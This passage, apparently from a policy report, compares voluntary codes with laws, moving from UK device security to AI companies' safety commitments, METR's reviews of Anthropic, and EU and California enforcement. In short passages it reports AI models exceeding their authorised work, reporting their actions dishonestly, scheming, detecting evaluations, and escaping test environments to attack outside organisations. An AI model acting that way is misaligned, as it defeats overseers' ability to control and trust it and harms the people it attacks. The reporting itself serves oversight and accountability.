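One part of the data suggests more specifically that British law had an effect. Since 2020 Copper Horse has applied a stricter test based on the British requirements. To pass, a company must have a policy and say when people who report flaws can expect a response. In 2023, 42 manufacturers (9.42%) passed. The number rose to 97 in 2024 and 136 (27.70%) in 2025. Over the same two years, the number with a policy but no timeline fell from 65 to 63. So the whole net increase in manufacturers with a policy since 2023 came from those that also give a timeline, as British law requires. Some of the new policies cite the Act.

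Apple and Amazon fail the second part of the stricter test even though both have large security teams, so that part measures what companies publish rather than how well they handle reports. In 2018, HP and the thermostat maker Hive became the first companies to pledge to follow the code. Seven years later, HP passed both parts of the test and Hive passed only the first.

### What British shops sell

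The retailer figures are closer to what the law covers. Since 2022 Copper Horse has also looked at popular devices sold by particular shops and websites in Britain, the European Union and the United States, and calculated what share of their makers have a policy.

| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 56% | 73% | 86% |
| European Union | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 38% | 45% | 78% |

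Britain and the EU started at the same level. In the year the British duties took effect, the British share rose by 17 points, against 5 in the EU and 7 in the United States, as one would expect if the law worked. A year later the comparison is much less helpful, because the American share rose by 32 points without a similar law.

Some of that jump comes from a change in method. In 2025 the researchers checked at most 15 manufacturers per retailer. At Walmart, they found policies at 8 of 29 manufacturers in 2024 and at 11 of 15 in 2025. Limiting the list to the most popular brands raises the share even if no company adopts a new policy. Another part of the jump may be a real effect of British law, since a manufacturer that writes a policy for British customers puts it on a website that everyone can read. If so, the comparison with American shops will understate what the law achieved.

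At Currys, John Lewis and Argos, three large British chains, every manufacturer checked in 2025 had a policy. Retailers also have duties under the Act, so a chain has a reason to drop a supplier that doesn't comply. On Amazon's British site, only 60% of the manufacturers checked had a policy, the lowest share for any retailer in the test. More than a year after the duties began, 11 of the 81 entries in the British sample still had no policy, which would break the law for most products.

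A policy can also exist without doing much good. Panesar and colleagues found that several recent adopters, such as the barbecue maker Weber, had put their policies in the legal section of a website or where readers could find them only through a search engine. HackerOne, a company that handles reports for manufacturers, publishes how often its clients respond within its recommended times. Weber did so 33% of the time and Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, 11%. Difficult hardware flaws take longer to investigate, so low figures don't always mean neglect, but people are unlikely to keep reporting flaws if nobody answers.

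### A law without penalties so far

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), Britain's product regulator, enforces the Act. It can order a company to comply, stop sales or recall products, and it can impose penalties of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

In the first year, OPSS (2025) assessed 82 devices and found that 75% of those covered by the law failed to comply in some respect. It also checked 152 manufacturers' policies for handling reported flaws and had to explain the requirements to more than half of the companies. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a regulator tends to look where it expects to find breaches, and a missing declaration counts as a failure just as a bad password does. OPSS notified the companies and reminded them of their duties. In its second year, which ended in March 2026, OPSS assessed over 100 more products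 and more than 200 policies, and described the work as "building evidence for future enforcement".

OPSS's published lists of formal enforcement actions for October 2024 to March 2026 contain none under the device law. Over roughly the same period, OPSS inspected 28 makers of toughened safety glass and banned the supply of non-compliant products nine times. It is evidently willing to use its powers where it sees a risk of injury, but has so far given device makers more time.

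Adoption therefore rose without anyone paying a fine. Corporate lawyers and large retailers probably caused much of the increase, because they act on a legal duty whether or not the regulator has punished anybody. Unbranded sellers on online marketplaces are less likely to act on a duty that nobody has been punished for breaching. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of manufacturers with a policy rose from 39.8% to 46.5% among those based in Europe, but only from 34.0% to 34.5% among those based in Asia. A few visible penalties might persuade companies that have no British lawyers or reputation to protect, but nobody can test that until OPSS imposes some.

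### Copies abroad

Australia adopted the same three requirements for devices made from 4 March 2026. Mondaq's commentary *Malfunctioning machines to mandatory standards* notes how closely the new rules match the British ones. Copying another country's rules takes a government little work, and it suits manufacturers, who can sell one version of a product in both countries. But Australia copied only what Britain had enacted, so the code's ten other guidelines stayed voluntary there too.

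The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a network, and it requires most of what Britain left voluntary, such as protecting stored data and limiting the ways attackers can get in. Manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years. Most duties apply from 11 December 2027. Companies that sell in both markets may then follow most of the British code because European law requires it.

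The technical standard on handling flaws, which European standards bodies are still writing, could weaken it. Panesar and colleagues criticise a draft that would let a company offer an ordinary customer service address as its contact for security reports. Researchers have had very poor experiences with such addresses, because the staff who read them often don't recognise a security report. Long-established international standards already cover this subject.

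### Was seven months a fair trial?

In May 2019, less than seven months after the final code was published, DCMS wrote that relying on industry to regulate itself "has not worked". The main figure behind this judgement came from the 2018 survey, which found that 90% of manufacturers offered no way to report flaws. The survey described the industry at about the time the code appeared, so it could not show whether the code was working.

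Seven months is also too short to judge the whole code. A manufacturer may need a year or more to redesign a product, and longer to sell old stock, but it can put up a page with a contact address in days. International standards on handling reported flaws existed before the code, and researchers had found several hundred thousand unprotected devices online in 2012, so DCMS was judging years of inaction as much as the response to its own code.

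In practice, the voluntary code got a much longer trial, because the law did not take effect until 2024. Four years after the code appeared, 27% of manufacturers had adopted one of its cheapest recommendations, and they knew a law was coming. At that pace, full adoption would have taken until about 2039. The government's verdict on the code was premature, but the later figures largely support it.

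Copper Horse also follows 48 companies that make connected devices for businesses. Of these, 44, or 92%, have a policy, although the British law is aimed at consumer products, which suggests that voluntary practice does not fail everywhere. These companies are probably larger and better run than the average maker of consumer devices. Their customers also employ security staff, who can ask about a supplier's policy before buying, which consumers rarely do.

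## What AI companies promised and what they did

AI companies' promises are much broader than a duty to publish a contact address, so they are harder to check. Companies made the main ones to the White House from July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments at the request of the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

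The first version applied only to models more powerful than the best in the industry, so a company that only matched its rivals could argue that it had no obligations. The September version compared each new model with the company's own most advanced one. Much of the wording was also vague. For example, companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams" without saying what powers those teams would have.

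Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on them. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

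The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last, with 4 (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | What the companies had shown by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders attack the models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 2 of the 16 covered every risk the commitment names |
| Share information about risks | 9 shared it with other companies; 2 had agreements to share it with the US government |
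| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Average score 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average score 34%; 8 companies scored zero |
| Make AI-generated sound and images identifiable | Average score 84% among the 8 companies with such models |
| Report publicly on what models can do and how safe they are | All 16 described capabilities; 15 described inappropriate uses |
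| Research risks to society | 2 showed that their trust and safety teams had real resources or authority |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | None met the part about helping citizens understand AI |

Companies did best on promises that already suited their interests. For example, describing what a model can do also advertises it. The low score for protecting weights is more worrying, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

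A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have excellent security that it prefers not to describe, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to get two of the three points for security, so companies could disclose at least some information about it. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

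The scores are also weak evidence that the promises changed what the companies did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Similarly, the countries that adopted the Basel banking rules were richer and less corrupt than the rest. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so we cannot know how many of its 25 points OpenAI would have earned without signing.

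### A deadline in Paris and a pledge in China

The Seoul commitments were more specific. Sixteen companies made them at the summit, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), and the number later reached 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

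The companies promised to assess the risks of their most capable models, to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not bring the risk back below the threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They were to publish all this in a framework before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025.

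Outsiders can easily check little beyond whether a company has published a framework. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published one. In a paper presented in June 2026, Zhang and colleagues count eight companies that broke the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. That 60% rate is well above the 27% of device makers that offered a way to report flaws four years after Britain's code appeared. But the 20 companies had each agreed to publish a framework by a set date, while most of the device makers had promised nothing.

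In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed separate commitments under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to assess the safety of models before public release and to keep testing them afterwards. Chinese regulations had required security assessments before release since August 2023, mainly to control content, so part of the pledge repeated a legal duty. A July 2025 update also covered the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

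Little is public about what the Chinese companies then did. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, surveyed 13 developers and found that only three had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not released the results. Like the White House scores, Concordia's count may miss testing that companies have not made public.

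### How a frontier safety policy works

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. It developed the policy with METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Most later policies have the same basic form, which the analyst Holden Karnofsky calls an "if-then commitment": if a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place. With this form, people who disagree about whether a danger is close can still agree on what to do if it arrives.

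A company first describes the capabilities that would be dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for them. Some tests are exams on dangerous knowledge, others set the model a long practical task, and others measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must add the safeguards its policy lists, such as filters on what users can ask or stronger protection for the model's weights. If these are not enough, the company is supposed to hold back the model or stop developing it.

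In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that preliminary evidence suggested the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, the first model to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

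A cautious policy can also require action before the tests are conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. Several companies took similar steps that year when they could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). These are the best examples of companies following their policies.

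The company makes nearly all the decisions. It writes the thresholds, chooses the tests, judges the results and can amend the policy. Sam McCandlish, the official responsible for Anthropic's policy, is one of the company's founders. In some policies, companies promise to inform the government when a model reaches a threshold, but this doesn't give the government a veto.

Vague thresholds give the company more discretion. Pistillo's example is OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which two reasonable people could apply differently. The phrase leaves room for discretion much as "reasonable business judgment" did in the first draft of the electricity industry's cybersecurity standards, but no regulator can order OpenAI to delete it. Policies can also omit a danger. OpenAI's 2023 framework did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, and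 researchers later found signs of it in OpenAI's models.

The tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a model could pass an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. A company could then follow its policy fully and still release a dangerous model.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised work and the other whether it reported its actions honestly.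 It was more persistent at finishing tasks, which customers like, but also more likely to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

OpenAI showed real restraint in giving up a finished product in a competitive market, and no outsider is known to have found the problem first. It is less clear that a written promise caused the decision. The thresholds that Zhang and colleagues list for the Preparedness Framework concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed on honesty and obedience. OpenAI may have treated honesty and obedience as part of the safeguards that a model with Critical cyber abilities needs, or it may have thought the model unfit to sell.

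OpenAI also had other reasons for caution. In June the Trump administration had asked it to release an earlier model, GPT-5.6, in stages, with approval customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. In July a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led OpenAI to conclude that isolated computer systems alone could not contain its most capable models, and it paused their training and evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, as Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

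The government was paying close attention, so the decision fits the view that codes work when companies expect regulators to step in. It does not show that OpenAI would have done the same under less scrutiny. The company also gave up little, since it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much safer the later model was, because OpenAI both set the standard and measured the model against it.

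### Promises that companies rewrote

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its policy's commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It had made much the same promise in Seoul, where it agreed not to develop a model "at all" under similar conditions. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone may lose its place to less careful rivals and may not make the world any safer.

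METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single step large enough to make anyone stop. METR had helped design the original policy, which makes his criticism more credible but may also make METR attached to that policy.

OpenAI made its promises depend on what other developers do before Anthropic did. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, and two of its senior executives cited global competition for leadership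 in AI.

The argument from competition is serious. Suppliers of synthetic DNA make it too, but they kept screening while they asked Congress to bind everyone, whereas Anthropic removed its promise to pause. That Anthropic did so openly is not much comfort. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic must have known in 2023 that it had competitors, and they were always likely to make pausing hurt.

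Changing a voluntary text is not a failure in itself. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines as scientists lowered their estimates of the danger. By contrast, while AI models were becoming more capable, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and six months later it raised its estimate of one of the main risks.

That higher estimate appears in the company's August 2026 risk report, the second in which Anthropic sets out how likely it thinks its models are to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that the risk from models acting against their instructions in important settings went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, which affected its rating for chemical and biological weapons. The company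 had therefore fallen short of its own written policy for most of a year without knowing. It deserves some credit for disclosing this, since outsiders would have had great difficulty finding out.

The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A new threshold may be better than the old one, particularly if tests showed that the old one measured the wrong thing. But when a company can change its thresholds between reports, a statement that no model has crossed them gives less assurance than it seems to.

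### What outside reviewers could see

METR reviewed parts of both risk reports. Its first review, published in May, examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests. It thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Without outside review, a similarly weak argument might lead to a wrong conclusion in a later report.

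For an October review of another section, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

The November review went much further. Between 12 August and 29 October Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and interviews with researchers. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could develop new models faster than anyone can check them.

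In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private report as less definite. That report's central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

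The public sentence was therefore true of the central estimate but misleading, because a reader would naturally have pictured something like 1.5 and would not have learned that Anthropic thought the true figure might exceed two. METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

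METR's estimate is imprecise. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. Estimates from the benchmark results alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. Staff at Anthropic guessed that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who writes code in an hour may still wait days for a training run.

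Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were commercially sensitive. METR did not endorse the reasoning, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

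Anthropic's reason is plausible. A method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to competitors, and spreading it could make the race more dangerous. But the redactions also protect the company's business, and nobody outside can tell which passages it removed for which purpose. Under the terms of its access, METR had the right to say where redactions affected its conclusions, but it could not demand documents, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. FERC, by contrast, can order changes to a weak electricity standard whether or not the industry agrees.

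Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote separately, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. METR's review may have hastened this admission, but so may legal concerns about withholding information from investors, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

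### Kept, or adjusted to fit?

AI companies have kept some promises and changed others, and how hard the promises were to keep explains much of the difference. Companies have generally tested their models, and several added safeguards when the results were worrying. These steps are fairly cheap for a large developer and also protect it from scandal. When a promise could have forced a company to fall behind its rivals for a long time, Anthropic deleted it and OpenAI gave itself a way out. The main exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which was delayed only briefly.

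The policies do more than describe what companies would do anyway. METR could accuse Anthropic of understating its progress towards a threshold only because Anthropic had written one down. Employees can also cite the policies in internal arguments, although outsiders cannot tell how often that works.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI and considers voluntary company commitments the weakest in design. He still includes them because, in practice, they govern the most capable systems. Laws that require some of these commitments have only begun to change that.

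Outside review is the part of the system that most needs strengthening, and companies still decide how much of it to allow. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. METR gained access because Anthropic invited it. A developer with more to hide could decline to invite anyone without breaking a promise.

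## How AI commitments have entered law

Developers of frontier AI now have legal duties in the European Union, California and South Korea that resemble their earlier voluntary commitments. A similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. China has binding rules for AI services, mostly about content. The US federal government still relies largely on voluntary commitments.

The table matches practices to laws. In each row, an earlier voluntary text recommended or promised something similar, but this does not prove that the text led to the law.

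| Practice | Earlier voluntary source | Legal provision | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack models to find dangers | White House commitments, 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(a) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Assess and reduce severe risks | Company policies, from 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(b) | Same | Same |
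| Protect models from theft | White House commitments, 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Same | Same |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Company policies, from 2023; Seoul commitments, 2024 | California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| The same | The same | New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Tell the government about dangers | White House commitments, 2023 | SB 53's duty to report incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
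| Manage risks throughout a model's life | Seoul commitments, 2024 | South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 32 | 30 million won (about $20,000) for disobeying an order | January 2026; fines postponed for at least a year |
| Label AI-generated content | Chinese technical guide, 2023 | China's labelling rules and standard | Set by other laws | September 2025 |
| Stop development if risks stay intolerable | Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | None | Not law |

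The promise in the last row could cost a company the most. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but none of these laws requires a company to stop developing one on its own initiative.

### Europe's optional code and compulsory duties

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Pasqua traces its requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. This supports the first-draft view for the Act as a whole, but not for its rules on frontier models, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had none. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving such models to codes of conduct, at first without penalties. That would have been displacement, but a month later negotiators agreed on binding duties and left the details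 to a code.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The company must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is open-source and not among the most capable. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU, have further duties. They must test the models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity.

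Words like "adequate" are vague, so the Act called for a code of practice to explain how companies could comply. If no satisfactory code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*. The code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

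The safety chapter has the same basic form as the companies' own frontier safety policies. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a company that signs must write a framework that sorts models into risk tiers by their measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be above any that current models have reached, and the company must estimate when it might build a model that passes the highest one. The framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code also replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. For example, a company has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

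Companies that sell AI models in Europe can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties apply to them either way. The Commission will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code. A company that doesn't sign must find another way to comply and explain it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that the company compare its own measures with those in the code and identify the gaps. The company may also have to answer more questions and give officials access to its models more often. The code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Similarly, a British firm that ignores an approved safety code must show that it complied with the law some other way.

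Officials have begun to treat the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) almost like a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses lawyers' methods for reading legislation to interpret a single commitment, about who inside a company is responsible for risk. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose, and ends with a checklist. Unlike a statute, however, the code allows signatories to withdraw at any time.

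Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21. The firms no longer listed are mostly small, and the large developers that signed remain. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer is on the list.

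In Europe, the law led to the code. The companies' policies came before both and shaped the code's content, but there is little sign that they prompted lawmakers to impose binding duties. Pistillo observed in early 2025 that the framework required by the code's second draft contained essentially the core elements of those policies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Two days earlier, the EU presented a new enforcement team of 38 officials (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The AI Office also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency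 requirements*).

On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

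Two incidents that summer led to a harder test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office thought them insufficient and demanded more, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

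Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during a test, as these did, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", which suggests that development is not wholly exempt. The exclusion also ends once a company releases a model, so the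 answer may depend on which models were involved. If the exemption applies, the Act will cover a model once customers have it but not while its developer is testing it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of less than €500 million up to €15 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face smaller fines and less scrutiny.

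So far the Commission has asked questions but punished nobody, which is not surprising after four months. It also has to rely heavily on what companies tell it, which is a more lasting weakness. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three European non-profit groups warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check for itself how much computing power a company used and what its tests found.

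### Did companies write the European code?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and received comments from about a thousand participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that AI companies had privileged access. The companies had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while civil society groups were mostly limited to written comments and large online meetings.

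The Commission describes the process as open to many interests and led by independent experts. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said when the final text appeared: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs". She meant this as a reason for companies to sign, but it would not reassure anyone who suspected that the industry had captured the process. The unequal roles of companies and other groups come partly from the Act itself, which lets the AI Office invite AI companies to "participate" in the drafting, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process".

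Companies complained that the code was too strict. Meta said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Successive drafts are better evidence of whether the text is balanced than complaints from both sides, since a company that is getting most of what it wants can still ask for more.

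| Subject | Earlier draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Second draft: where possible, on a scale comparable between companies | Measurable, but each company defines its own |
| Forecasts | Second draft: best-effort estimates of when risks will arrive | Estimates of when models will pass the highest tier |
| Discrimination | First draft: large-scale discrimination listed as a systemic risk | Not one of the four risks every signatory must assess |
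| Outside testing | First draft: independent testing encouraged and partly required | Required, with exceptions |

Dropping the common scale gives companies more freedom but makes their policies harder to compare. The change is defensible, because tests of dangerous capabilities are immature and a bad common scale might be worse than none. But the second draft already called for the scale only "where possible", so the experts could have kept a common scale as an aim without forcing anyone to use a bad one.

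Removing discrimination from the compulsory list also reduced companies' work. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to the removal in March 2025. The argument for it is that less advanced systems also discriminate and other EU laws cover discrimination, whereas few other laws cover an AI model that helps someone build a weapon. The final code still requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks.

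The final code requires companies to have their models tested by independent evaluators, an idea Google had publicly criticised. Companies are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could apply often, because few organisations can do this work.

No company could veto the text, and the Commission could credibly threaten to impose common rules if the code failed. But the Commission wanted signatures, and a large company's refusal would have embarrassed it, as Meta's did, so companies had some bargaining power even without a vote. The changes in the drafts are consistent with weak, corrosive capture on particular points. They don't prove it by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the experts had defensible reasons and nobody has shown that lobbying decided the outcome.

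Companies will have further chances to influence the code. The AI Office must review it at least every two years, and already chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply it.

### California lets the company set the threshold

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

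SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a frontier safety policy (a "framework" in the law) for catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers such as weapons or loss of control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

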